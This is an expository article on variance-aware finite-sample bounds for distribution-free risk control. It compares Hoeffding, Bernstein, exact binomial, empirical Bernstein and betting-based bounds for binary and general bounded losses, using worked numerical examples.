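# Variance-aware finite-sample bounds in risk control: binary losses and general bounded losses

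## What does risk control promise, and when must a bound hold at every threshold?

Risk control is a family of statistical methods for limiting how often, or how badly, a predictive system errs. The methods treat the system as a black box. They measure its errors on labelled examples that were not used in training, then adjust one setting until the expected error is below a level the user has chosen. Ordinary testing on held-out data also produces an error estimate, but risk control adds a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, the expected error is below that level. The guarantee holds at the actual sample size and for any distribution of the data.

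The certificate uses a concentration inequality, a theorem about how far an average over n examples can be from the true mean. The most familiar inequalities use only n and the range of the error. Others also use the variance of the error, and give much tighter certificates when the variance is small. Whether the second kind can replace the first depends on how the user measures error and what they do with the data before choosing a setting.

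### A classifier with one adjustable threshold

Suppose a classifier lists the objects in a photograph. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label ("dog", "train", "chair") and reports every label whose score exceeds 1 − t, where t is the threshold. At t = 0 it reports nothing. As t rises the list grows, and at t = 1 it contains every label with a positive score. A larger t makes the classifier more cautious about missing objects, but it also puts more wrong labels on the list.

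A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that scores one prediction, where 0 is best. Two losses suit this classifier. The first is a binary loss, which is 1 if the list misses any true label and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of true labels missed, which is a general bounded loss because it can also take values between 0 and 1. If a photograph shows five objects and the system lists four of them, the binary loss is 1 and the share missed is 0.2.

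Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, compared the two choices on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. With the target set at 10% in both cases, requiring every label to be present led to longer lists than limiting the average share of labels missed.

Both losses are monotone, meaning that neither increases on any example as the threshold t rises. Raising t only adds labels to the list, so it never causes a new miss.

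The risk L(t) is the expected loss at threshold t on a new example. We can't observe it, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss at t over n calibration points, the labelled examples held back from training. The theory assumes that the calibration points are independent draws from the same distribution as future examples. The classifier need not be accurate, and Bates and colleagues point out that the training data may come from a different distribution.

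The user names two numbers: the level α, which is the risk one is willing to accept, and the failure probability δ, the chance that the certificate is wrong. Write t̂ for the threshold selected with the help of the calibration data. The promise is then

P( L(t̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration sample. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each collected their own sample and followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them in the long run would deploy a system whose risk is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds the expected loss, averaged over these teams as well as over new examples, so a team with an unlucky sample may exceed α as long as other teams' risks are low enough to keep the average at or below α. The high-probability guarantee limits the proportion of teams that exceed α by any amount.

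One set of numbers will serve throughout: n = 1,000 calibration points, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.05.

### When α comes first, a bound at one threshold is enough

Suppose a formula U(t) turns the calibration data into an upper bound on the risk at t. It is a pointwise bound if, for each threshold fixed in advance,

P( L(t) ≤ U(t) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies one, for example, by adding to the empirical risk a margin that depends only on n and δ.

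Bates and colleagues use such a bound by starting at the most cautious threshold and lowering t for as long as U(t) stays below α. They stop at t̂, the smallest threshold such that U lies below α everywhere above it. The risk guarantee holds at t̂ with the full δ and no correction. This is surprising because the bound is guaranteed at only one threshold at a time, while the procedure checks U at many thresholds and stops at one that depends on the data. The short proof assumes, for convenience, that L is continuous, a condition that Bates and colleagues say minor modifications can remove.

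1. Let t\* be the smallest threshold at which the true risk is at most α. If L exceeds α anywhere, continuity gives L(t\*) = α; if it exceeds α nowhere, every threshold is safe and there is nothing to prove. Nobody knows t\*, but it depends only on L and α. The calibration sample has no influence on it.
2. Suppose the procedure fails, so that L(t̂) > α. Because L never rises with t, t̂ must lie below t\*.
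3. On its way down to t̂ the procedure therefore passed t\*, and it could only do so because U(t\*) < α.
4. But α = L(t\*). So U(t\*) < L(t\*), which means that the upper bound failed at t\*. Since t\* is a fixed threshold, this happens with probability at most δ.

The procedure can therefore fail only if the bound fails at one particular threshold. This follows from monotonicity, and Bates and colleagues note that without monotonicity they would need a uniform convergence result to get a similar guarantee.

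Monotonicity also lets the user look at the data again and choose a more cautious threshold than t̂ without losing the guarantee. If the risk at t̂ is at most α, so is the risk at every larger threshold. Problems arise only if the user wants a threshold below t̂ or a certificate for a different α from the one first chosen.

### When α or t comes from the data, the bound must be uniform

The first step of the proof fails if α depends on the calibration sample, because t\* then depends on the sample too, and a pointwise bound gives no guarantee at such a threshold. The same problem arises when a user picks a threshold t̂ by some other criterion and then reports U(t̂) as the certified level.

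Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, describe a physician whose diagnostic tool, set to miss the true diagnosis at most 1% of the time, returns seven candidate diagnoses. Relaxing the level to 2% would cut the list to three, and most practitioners would accept the higher miss rate for the shorter list. The paper compares relaxing the level after seeing the list to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The standard guarantee in conformal prediction is of the averaged kind, but the problem is the same, because the guarantee holds only for a level fixed before anyone saw the data.

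A uniform bound repairs it. The condition is now

P( L(t) ≤ U(t) for all t simultaneously ) ≥ 1 − δ.

When the event inside the brackets occurs, the bound holds at every threshold, so the user may choose t̂ in any way, even without a selection rule, and certify α = U(t̂). *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes* (Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini, 2025) studies the more general problem of estimating the mean of a monotone random function at all points at once, and gives risk functions of this kind as an application.

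Protection against every selection rule requires a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously, and such a bound is also sufficient, though it may be more than a known, well-behaved rule needs. Suppose a pointwise bound fails at any given threshold with probability 0.05 but fails at one or more thresholds with probability 0.3. A rule that selects a failing threshold whenever one exists would then give wrong certificates 30% of the time. Nobody would adopt that rule on purpose, but a user looking for an attractive trade-off tends to favour thresholds where the empirical risk happens to fall below the true risk, and the bound is more likely to fail there.

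The alternative is to split the data, choosing α on one part and certifying on the other. A pointwise bound is then valid, but fewer points are left for the certificate. Halving 1,000 calibration points makes the random error of the average about 1.4 times as large.

### How much damage a natural choice does

Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, measured the effect of ignoring the problem. They trained a neural network on about 60,000 MS-COCO images, used another 1,000 to pick the best version, and kept the remaining 60,000 or so for the experiment. The system reports labels by the threshold rule described above. The loss to certify is the share of true labels it misses, and the expected loss is the false negative rate.

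Their simulated user chooses a threshold without first fixing α, aiming to balance missed labels against spurious ones. At each threshold, the user computes two averages over the calibration points: the share of true labels missed and the share of absent labels wrongly listed. The user picks the threshold t̂ that minimises the sum of the two, then uses a tight pointwise bound due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, with δ = 0.1, to decide what false negative rate to certify at t̂.

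Checking the certificates requires the true risk, which is unknown for real photographs. In each of 20,000 runs, Nguyen and colleagues therefore split their 60,000 images randomly in half, drew n calibration points from one half, and treated the average loss on the other half as the true risk. The false negative rate exceeded the certified level in 14% of runs at both n = 300 and n = 500. The bound allows 10% for a threshold fixed in advance.

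Simulation noise cannot explain the difference, since with 20,000 runs it amounts to about a quarter of a percentage point. Using a finite stand-in for the truth cannot explain it either, since a rough calculation suggests that at n = 500 this adds only about 3% to the variance of the comparison. The excess is real but moderate, at four extra failures in a hundred, and it comes from one dataset and one rule that Nguyen and colleagues call stylized. Another rule might do less harm, or much more. This should worry practitioners, because the rule invalidates the certificate even though it optimises a sensible criterion and is not designed to exploit it.

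Their remedy is a uniform bound obtained by resampling the calibration data. At n = 500, the gap between certified and true risk was on average about 0.01 wider with this bound than with the pointwise method. That is a small increase, but the guarantee is only asymptotic. It becomes exact as n grows and is not proven to hold for any particular n. They also prove a uniform bound that holds at every sample size, but it does not take the variance into account.

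### The union bound

The simplest way to get from pointwise to uniform guarantees is the union bound. For any events A₁, …, A_N, however they depend on one another,

P( at least one of them occurs ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(A_N).

Suppose the upper bound at each of N thresholds fails with probability at most δ/N instead of δ. These failure probabilities sum to at most δ, so by the union bound, all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 thresholds and δ = 0.05, each bound must hold with probability at least 0.9995.

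If the loss is non-increasing in the threshold, bounds at the N grid thresholds also give a bound at every other threshold from the lowest grid point upwards. For t between grid points or above the highest one, the risk L(t) is at most the risk at the nearest grid point below t, so the bound there also holds at t, though it is somewhat loose.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) applies the union bound, known in statistics as the Bonferroni correction, to a related task. The method fixes α in advance, tests whether the risk at each threshold on a grid exceeds α, and returns the thresholds that pass. The user may then choose among these with the same data, for example by picking the one that does best on a second performance measure. The method's main attraction is that it does not require monotonicity.

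For a Hoeffding-type bound, whose margin grows with the square root of log(1/δ), correcting for 100 thresholds instead of one widens the margin by a factor of only about 1.6 when δ = 0.05, and correcting for 500 widens it by about 1.75. Much of this widening is unnecessary, because neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same lists of labels and hence nearly the same errors. A sample that underestimates the risk at one threshold usually underestimates it at the next, but the union bound adds up these overlapping failures as if they were separate. When α is fixed and the risk is nearly monotone, Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the correction, much as Bates and colleagues do, by testing thresholds in order from the most cautious downwards and stopping at the first that does not pass. This shortcut is not available when α can be chosen freely.

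### Variance, and the most a loss can have

The variance of a random quantity X with mean μ is the expected squared distance from the mean, E[(X − μ)²], which equals E[X²] − μ². For a loss it describes how much the score differs from one example to the next. The mean limits it:

If X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean μ, then X² ≤ X, so E[X²] ≤ μ and the variance is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). The variance equals this bound only if X² = X with probability 1, which means X takes only the values 0 and 1.

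A binary loss therefore always has the largest variance possible for its mean. The mean determines the variance, so if the risk is 0.05, the variance must be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A general bounded loss with the same mean can vary far less. Suppose every photograph shows ten objects, and the system finds all ten in half of the photographs and nine in the other half. The share missed is then 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. Its mean is again 0.05, but its variance is only 0.0025, which is 19 times smaller.

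The running example compares two systems that each have an empirical risk of 0.05, so the average loss alone doesn't distinguish them. One has a binary loss with variance 0.0475, and the other has a general bounded loss with variance 0.0025. They cannot be the same classifier at the same threshold, because the second system misses one object in half of all photographs, which would give it a binary risk of 0.5. Over 1,000 calibration points, the standard deviation of the average loss, √(variance/n), is about 0.0069 for the binary loss and 0.0016 for the other.

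## Why is Hoeffding's bound loose when the loss varies little?

The average loss of the general bounded system fluctuates about four times less than that of the binary one, so 1,000 calibration points should pin down its risk more precisely. Hoeffding's inequality nevertheless gives both the same margin. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(t) ≤ empirical risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

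At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, so an empirical risk of 0.05 gives a certified level of 0.089 for either system. *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994; reprinted from 1963) states that the bounds depend only on the endpoints of the ranges, which here are always 0 and 1. One step of the proof removes the variance, and a different choice at that step gives a bound that depends on it.

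### Hoeffding's inequality from an exponential moment

For a fixed threshold, let X₁, …, X_n be the losses on the calibration points, X̄ the empirical risk, μ the risk and σ² the variance of the loss. A certificate fails when X̄ is too far below μ, so the proof uses the shortfall of a single loss, Z = μ − X, which has mean 0 and variance σ².

1. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a value c with probability at most m/c. Applied to the exponential of λ times the summed shortfalls, for any λ > 0, it gives P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λ(Z₁ + … + Z_n))].
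2. The calibration points are independent, so the expectation on the right is the n-th power of E[e^(λZ)]. Write K(λ) for the logarithm of E[e^(λZ)]. Setting the whole right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

   μ − X̄ ≤ K(λ)/λ + ln(1/δ)/(nλ).

3. At λ = 0 both K and its slope are 0, because Z has mean 0. The size of K therefore depends on its second derivative. Maurer (2012), in *Thermodynamics and concentration*, shows that this derivative is itself a variance: the one Z would have if we multiplied the probability of each outcome z by e^(λz) and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. Call it the tilted variance. At λ = 0 it equals σ².
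4. Nobody knows the tilted variance, so Hoeffding's route replaces it with the largest variance possible. The limit m(1 − m) on the variance of a loss with mean m is never more than 1/4. Tilting changes the probabilities but leaves the endpoints where they were, so 1/4 is a valid cap for every λ. Integrating twice gives K(λ) ≤ λ²/8.
5. The margin is now λ/8 + ln(1/δ)/(nλ). It is smallest at λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n), where it equals √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

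The best λ depends on n and δ but not on the sample, so we can optimise it in advance without loosening the bound.

The looseness comes from step 4. A loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of 1/4. The binary loss in the running example has about a fifth of that variance, and the general bounded loss has a hundredth.

### Keeping the variance: Bennett and Bernstein

Suppose σ² is known. Maurer bounds the tilted variance by σ²e^λ, using only the fact that Z is at most 1. The argument is short. A variance never exceeds the mean squared distance from any fixed point, so the tilted variance is at most E[Z²e^(λZ)] / E[e^(λZ)]. The denominator is at least 1 because the exponential function is convex and Z has mean 0 (Jensen's inequality). The numerator is at most e^λ·σ² because Z ≤ 1. Integrating σ²e^λ twice gives

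K(λ) ≤ σ²(e^λ − 1 − λ).

For small λ the right-hand side is close to σ²λ²/2. Hoeffding's version, λ²/8, is the same expression with 1/4 in place of σ².

With the best λ, this bound on K yields Bennett's inequality:

P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp( −nσ² · h(ε/σ²) ), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

A computer can solve it for ε at a given δ, but there is no simple formula. Bernstein's inequality sacrifices a little precision to get one. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, gives the proof. Its main ingredient is a comparison of power series, which shows that e^λ − 1 − λ is at most λ²/(2(1 − λ/3)) for λ between 0 and 3. Substituting this into the margin from step 2, and writing w for λ/(1 − λ/3), gives

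μ − X̄ ≤ σ²w/2 + ln(1/δ)/(nw) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The last term doesn't involve w. The other two are smallest together at w = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)), and the result is Bernstein's inequality in the form used from here on. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(t) ≤ empirical risk + √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

Papers differ in what they call this formula and in its constants. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) calls it Bennett's inequality, from which it also follows. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives a Bernstein bound whose last term has the factor 2 instead of 1/3.

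### The two terms in the running example

| Margin at n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | Binary loss, σ² = 0.0475 | General bounded loss, σ² = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0387 | 0.0387 |
| Bernstein: variance term | 0.0169 | 0.0039 |
| Bernstein: range term | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Bernstein: total | 0.0179 | 0.0049 |
| Bennett | 0.0178 | 0.0048 |

With a known variance, the certified level falls from 0.089 to 0.068 for the binary loss and to 0.055 for the general bounded loss. Bennett's inequality improves on Bernstein's only in the fourth decimal place, so Bernstein's simpler formula is almost as tight here.

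The variance term, √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n), is the standard deviation of the average loss, σ/√n, times a factor that depends only on δ. At δ = 0.05 the factor is about 2.45. A factor of 1.64 would be enough if the average were exactly normally distributed, but the guarantee has to hold for every distribution.

The range term, ln(1/δ)/(3n), is there because an average of bounded quantities can have a longer tail than a normal distribution with the same variance. Rare, large deviations behave like a Poisson count, the number of independent rare events in a fixed period, which far exceeds its mean more often than a normal variable would. The link is exact in Bennett's inequality, where σ²(e^λ − 1 − λ) is the function K of a Poisson count with variance σ², measured from its mean. *The Bennett-Orlicz norm* (2017) also notes that h appears in exponential bounds for Poisson variables. The range term shrinks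 as 1/n and the variance term only as 1/√n, so with enough data the variance term dominates.

The range term is larger than necessary when the risk is low. Seldin's statement of the theorem multiplies this term by b, the furthest a loss can fall below its mean μ. The usual form sets b = 1, which is always valid. Since a loss can't fall below 0, b = μ is also valid, and we can solve the resulting inequality for the unknown μ. In the running example, this reduces the margin for the general bounded loss from 0.0049 to 0.0039.

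### How many calibration points the variance saves

To reach a margin of width w, Hoeffding's inequality needs n = ln(1/δ)/(2w²) points. The variance term alone needs n = 2σ² ln(1/δ)/w². The ratio of the two is

1/(4σ²),

which is about 5 for the binary loss and 100 for the general bounded loss. Equivalently, as Maurer and Pontil put it for large n, the variance-aware interval is close to 2σ times as wide as Hoeffding's.

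The range term in Bernstein's inequality makes the actual saving smaller. Bernstein's inequality reaches Hoeffding's margin of 0.0387 with 239 points for the binary loss and 48 for the general bounded loss, which reduces the sample size by factors of about 4 and 21. These factors approach their limits as the margin narrows. At n = 1,000, Bernstein's inequality gives the general bounded loss a margin of 0.0049, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 63,000 points to match it.

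How small must n be for the range term to cancel the gain? Comparing the two margins shows that Bernstein's is the narrower one whenever

n > 2 ln(1/δ) / (9(1 − 2σ)²).

With δ = 0.05, three points are enough to see a gain for the binary loss, and one point is enough for the other loss. A smaller δ could reverse the order, but for the binary loss at n = 1,000, δ would need more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. So the gain practically never disappears when the variance is known and well below 1/4. It does disappear when σ is close to 1/2, because the right-hand side then becomes very large.

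A more practical limit is the point at which the range term equals the variance term, because reducing the variance further then helps little. This happens at n = ln(1/δ)/(18σ²), which is 67 points for the general bounded loss. Even there, Bernstein's margin is about a fifth of Hoeffding's. A union bound over many thresholds also increases the range term's share of the margin, because it makes δ smaller at each threshold. With 500 thresholds, that share grows from about 21% to 31% for this loss.

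*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reports that, at a more ordinary standard deviation of 0.3 times the range and n = 5,000, its Bernstein bound is about 44% tighter than its Hoeffding bound. Those bounds are on an expected deviation, so their constants differ from those in the formulas above, which give a similar 39%.

### Why small variances are common in risk control

Users of risk control want a low risk, and a low risk makes the variance low. Since σ² is at most μ(1 − μ), a loss with mean 0.01 has variance below 0.01 even if it is binary. Bates and colleagues say users would generally choose levels α between 0.001 and 0.1. For binary losses with risks of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the factor 1/(4σ²) is about 3, 25 and 250. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a classifier with a risk of about 0.03 on the MASSIVE dataset, where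 the loss variance is about 0.029, compared with the 0.25 implicit in Hoeffding's inequality.

With 1,000 calibration points, the margin in Hoeffding's inequality is 0.039, so the inequality cannot certify α = 0.01 even for a system that made no errors on the calibration sample. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 points, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 1.5 million.

Averaging within each example can lower the variance further. Suppose a loss is the share of m labels, or m tokens of a text, that a system gets wrong, and that each is wrong with probability μ. If the errors are independent, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/m. With μ = 0.05 and 19 labels per photograph this gives 0.0025, the value in the running example. Errors on the same photograph are seldom independent, though, since a dark or cluttered image makes all of its labels harder. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance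 becomes

μ(1 − μ) · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ).

In this example, a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the variance, to 0.007, and adding more labels cannot reduce it below 0.00475.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports the mean and variance of losses on eight datasets, averaged over five language models. In one task, the models fill in the fields of a structured record, and the loss falls as more fields are correct. This loss had a mean of 0.033 and a variance of 0.007, less than a quarter of the variance of a binary loss with the same mean. If we compare only the leading terms of the two bounds, Bernstein's inequality would need about 1/36 as many data points as Hoeffding's.

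On the other seven datasets, which cover finding names in text, answering questions and classification, the variances lay between 0.156 and 0.242, so the saving is at most a factor of 1.6. For the set of science questions, with variance 0.242, the condition above implies that Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's only with more than about 2,600 points, and the dataset has 400. The loss for finding names also averages over several items per text, yet its variance was high. But the models' average risks on these seven datasets ran from 0.33 to 0.80, far above any level a user would want to certify. Kotte measured them over all inputs, before applying a threshold to screen out unreliable answers. A threshold that lowers the risk to 0.05 also lowers the variance to 0.0475 or less.

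### When the loss does not vary at all

Suppose every photograph shows twenty objects and the system always misses exactly one. The loss is 0.05 on every example, its variance is 0, and the empirical risk equals the true risk after a single observation. Bates and colleagues point out that with zero variance, the upper bound could be the empirical risk itself, with no margin. Hoeffding's margin is still 0.039 at n = 1,000, and halving it takes 4,000 points.

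Bernstein's inequality leaves a margin of 0.001 here because of the simplification used to derive its formula. When σ² = 0, the bound on K is 0 for every λ, so the margin from step 2 reduces to ln(1/δ)/(nλ), which approaches 0 as λ increases. Bennett's inequality allows any positive λ and gives a margin of 0 in the limit. Bernstein's requires λ < 3, so its margin can't fall below ln(1/δ)/(3n).

All of this requires the user to know that the variance is 0, which identical losses in a sample do not establish. Suppose the system misses one object in twenty on most photographs but every object on one photograph in a thousand. The risk is then about 0.051, yet 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no such photograph and show a constant loss of 0.05. A user who reported 0.05 as the upper bound would be wrong in all of those samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical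 image analysis*, warn against intervals that shrink to a point like this because they hide the uncertainty about cases absent from the sample. Maurer and Pontil similarly object that the inequality's right-hand side contains a variance that nobody can observe, and a bound that substitutes an estimate needs an extra margin for the error in that estimate.

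## Which bounds at a single threshold adapt to an unknown variance?

A binary loss with risk R has variance R(1 − R), so a test of whether the risk could be R automatically uses the right variance. With a general bounded loss, the user has to estimate the variance from the same 1,000 points used to compute the empirical risk. The bounds below are all pointwise and differ mostly in how much margin they add because the variance is unknown.

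### Binary losses: counting the errors

Suppose the system makes k errors on the n calibration points. If the risk is R, then k has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The exact upper bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is

U = the largest R for which P( Binomial(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ.

The upper bound U rules out every risk under which k or fewer errors in n samples would have probability below δ. The bound fails only if it rules out the true risk. That requires an error count so low that, under the true risk, the probability of a count that low or lower is below δ. Software can compute U directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

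In the running example, k is 50 and U is 0.063. The margin of 0.013 is a third of Hoeffding's and smaller than the 0.018 that Bernstein's inequality gives with a known variance. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are both derived by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential, which overstates the tail probability, while the exact bound sums the tail probability directly. If the system made no errors, U would be 1 − δ^(1/n), or about 0.003, compared with 0.039 from Hoeffding's inequality. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact bound when the loss is binary.

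The relative-entropy bound is an approximation that avoids binomial sums. Hoeffding proved it in the same 1963 paper as his simpler inequality. For any t below the risk R,

P( empirical risk ≤ t ) ≤ exp( −n · kl(t, R) ), where kl(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R)).

kl(t, R) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and R. It is 0 when t = R and grows as they move apart. The upper bound is the largest R for which kl(empirical risk, R) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, which a computer finds by bisection. In the running example, the bound is 0.069.

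Since kl(t, R) is always at least 2(R − t)², the relative-entropy bound is never looser than the simple Hoeffding bound. When t is close to R, kl(t, R) is close to (R − t)²/(2R(1 − R)). Hoeffding's 2(R − t)² equals (R − t)²/(2 · 1/4), so the relative-entropy bound in effect replaces 1/4 with the binary variance R(1 − R), and the gain is largest when the risk is low.

### Hoeffding–Bentkus: every loss treated as nearly binary

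The relative-entropy bound also holds for general bounded losses. An exponential function is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the line joining its endpoints. Among all losses with mean R, the binary loss therefore has the largest exponential moment, and a bound proved for the binary loss covers the rest. But the bound then allows for the binary variance, whatever the actual variance is. In the running example, the bound for the general bounded system is also 0.069.

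Bentkus's inequality makes a similar comparison with the binomial distribution itself. For any loss between 0 and 1,

P( empirical risk ≤ t ) ≤ e · P( Binomial(n, R) ≤ nt, rounded up ),

where e is about 2.718. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, as Bates and colleagues define it, takes the smaller of the two tail bounds at each R and rules out R if the result is below δ. In the running example the Bentkus part is the tighter one, and the certified level is 0.066.

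The formula uses only n, δ and the empirical risk, so two systems with an empirical risk of 0.05 get the same bound, 0.066, even if one of them has exactly the same loss on every example. For a binary loss, the factor e makes the bound only about 0.004 larger than the exact bound, but for a loss with low variance, most of the margin above the empirical risk is unnecessary.

### Empirical Bernstein: estimating the variance first

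The direct way to use the variance is to bound it from the data and put that bound into Bernstein's inequality. Write s² for the sample variance of the losses (with divisor n − 1). Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation satisfies

σ ≤ s + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ).

Their proof uses the fact that replacing one loss by another can only change the sample variance by a limited amount, and by less when the sample variance is small. They then allow a failure probability of δ/2 for this inequality and δ/2 for Bernstein's. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Substituting gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

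L(t) ≤ empirical risk + √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 from Bernstein's range term and 2 from the uncertainty about σ. For the general bounded loss in the running example, s is 0.05, but the upper limit on σ is 0.136, nearly three times as large. The margin is 0.0129, of which 0.0043 comes from the variance term and 0.0086, or two thirds, from the last term. The variance term is larger than the last term only above about 4,000 calibration points.

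The certified level is 0.063. By coincidence, the exact bound gives the same level for the binary system, even though that system's loss has 19 times the variance. Applied to the binary loss, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.077, looser than every other bound so far except the simple Hoeffding bound.

Part of the last term is unavoidable. Suppose all 1,000 calibration losses equal 0.05. The true loss might be 1 on a small fraction p of examples, none of which were sampled. The chance of missing them all is (1 − p)^1000, which is above 5% when p is below 0.00299. The risk could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00299, or 0.0528. An upper bound below this would be wrong more than 5% of the time for some such distribution, so no valid bound can have a margin below 0.0028 on this sample. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.0086, three times the minimum.

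Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) reduce the excess in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*. They point out that earlier inequalities for σ use a conservative limit on how much the sample variance fluctuates, and their inequality instead estimates that fluctuation from the data. In the running example, suppose the loss is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability. Every squared deviation from the mean is then 0.0025, so the sample variance hardly fluctuates. A rough calculation with a well-chosen constant weight puts the upper limit on σ near 0.08 instead of 0.136, and Bernstein's inequality then gives a margin of about 0.008.

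The paper calls a bound sharp if, for large n, its width matches that of Bernstein's inequality with the true variance, including the constants. Maurer and Pontil's bound is not sharp, because its variance term contains ln(2/δ) where Bernstein's has ln(1/δ). Splitting δ unevenly between the mean and the variance, with the variance's share shrinking as n grows, makes the bound sharp. At n = 1,000, assigning 0.04 to the mean and 0.01 to the variance reduces the margin only from 0.0129 to 0.0128.

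A bigger improvement comes from dropping the separate inequality for σ. Howard and colleagues, and later Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, proved bounds in which the squared errors of a running prediction take the place of the variance. In the simplest form, with a constant λ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, the margin is

[ ln(1/δ) + ψ(λ) · Σ (Xᵢ − μ̂ᵢ₋₁)² ] / (nλ), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

and μ̂ᵢ₋₁ is a prediction of loss i from the losses before it, such as their average. With λ = 0.7 the margin in the running example is about 0.006, half of Maurer and Pontil's. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives a tighter closed-form bound of this family, one that is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

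### Betting against a candidate risk

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turned the test of each candidate risk into a game. To test whether the risk could be as high as R, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the calibration points in order, betting each time that the loss will be below R. The loss L_j multiplies her wealth by 1 − ν_j(L_j − R). The bet size ν_j lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on earlier losses, but not on L_j. After i points her wealth is

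K_i(R) = (1 − ν₁(L₁ − R)) × … × (1 − ν_i(L_i − R)).

The upper bound follows in four steps.

1. If the true risk is R or higher, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened before. Her wealth is never negative and can't grow on average. Such a process is a nonnegative supermartingale.
2. Ville's inequality says that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. To see why, let the gambler stop as soon as her wealth reaches 1/δ. Her expected final wealth is still at most 1, and Markov's inequality does the rest.
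3. Rule out R if her wealth exceeded 1/δ, here 20, at any point in the game. Every multiplier increases with R, so if this rules out one value it also rules out all larger ones. The upper bound is the point where the ruled-out values begin.
4. This bound is below the true risk only if the wealth in the game played at the true risk exceeded 20, which has probability at most 5%.

The variance enters through the size of the bets. For small bets, the logarithm of the final wealth is close to

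nν(R − empirical risk) − nν²σ²/2.

Setting this equal to ln(1/δ) and choosing the best ν, √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)), gives R − empirical risk = √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n), which is Bernstein's variance term with the true variance. Bates and colleagues, who adapted the method to one-sided bounds, replace σ² in the formula for ν with a running estimate from the earlier losses and cap ν at 1.

An inaccurate variance estimate slows the growth of wealth and widens the bound, but it can't make the bound invalid, because the four steps work for any bet sizes fixed before the next loss. Betting therefore needs no guarantee for its variance estimate. The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil does need one, which uses half of δ and accounts for most of the bound's last term.

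For the general bounded loss with values 0 and 0.1, the formula for ν gives 1.55, so ν is capped at 1 once the running estimate has fallen from its starting value of 1/4, which takes about 110 points. The certified level is then about 0.054, slightly below the level from Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. For the binary loss, the certified level is about 0.07, so the exact bound is still better.

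The result inconveniently depends on the order of the calibration points, so the user has to fix the order before seeing the losses. Kotte plays the game in 22 orders specified in advance and keeps the lowest final wealth. This is valid because the lowest wealth never exceeds the wealth from any single order, but it makes the bound somewhat looser.

### Approaching the width of the normal approximation

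For large n, the betting bound and Bernstein's inequality both have a margin of about 2.45 standard errors at δ = 0.05, compared with 1.64 for the normal approximation. Two methods have margins that approach 1.64 standard errors as n grows and, unlike the normal approximation, are valid at every sample size.

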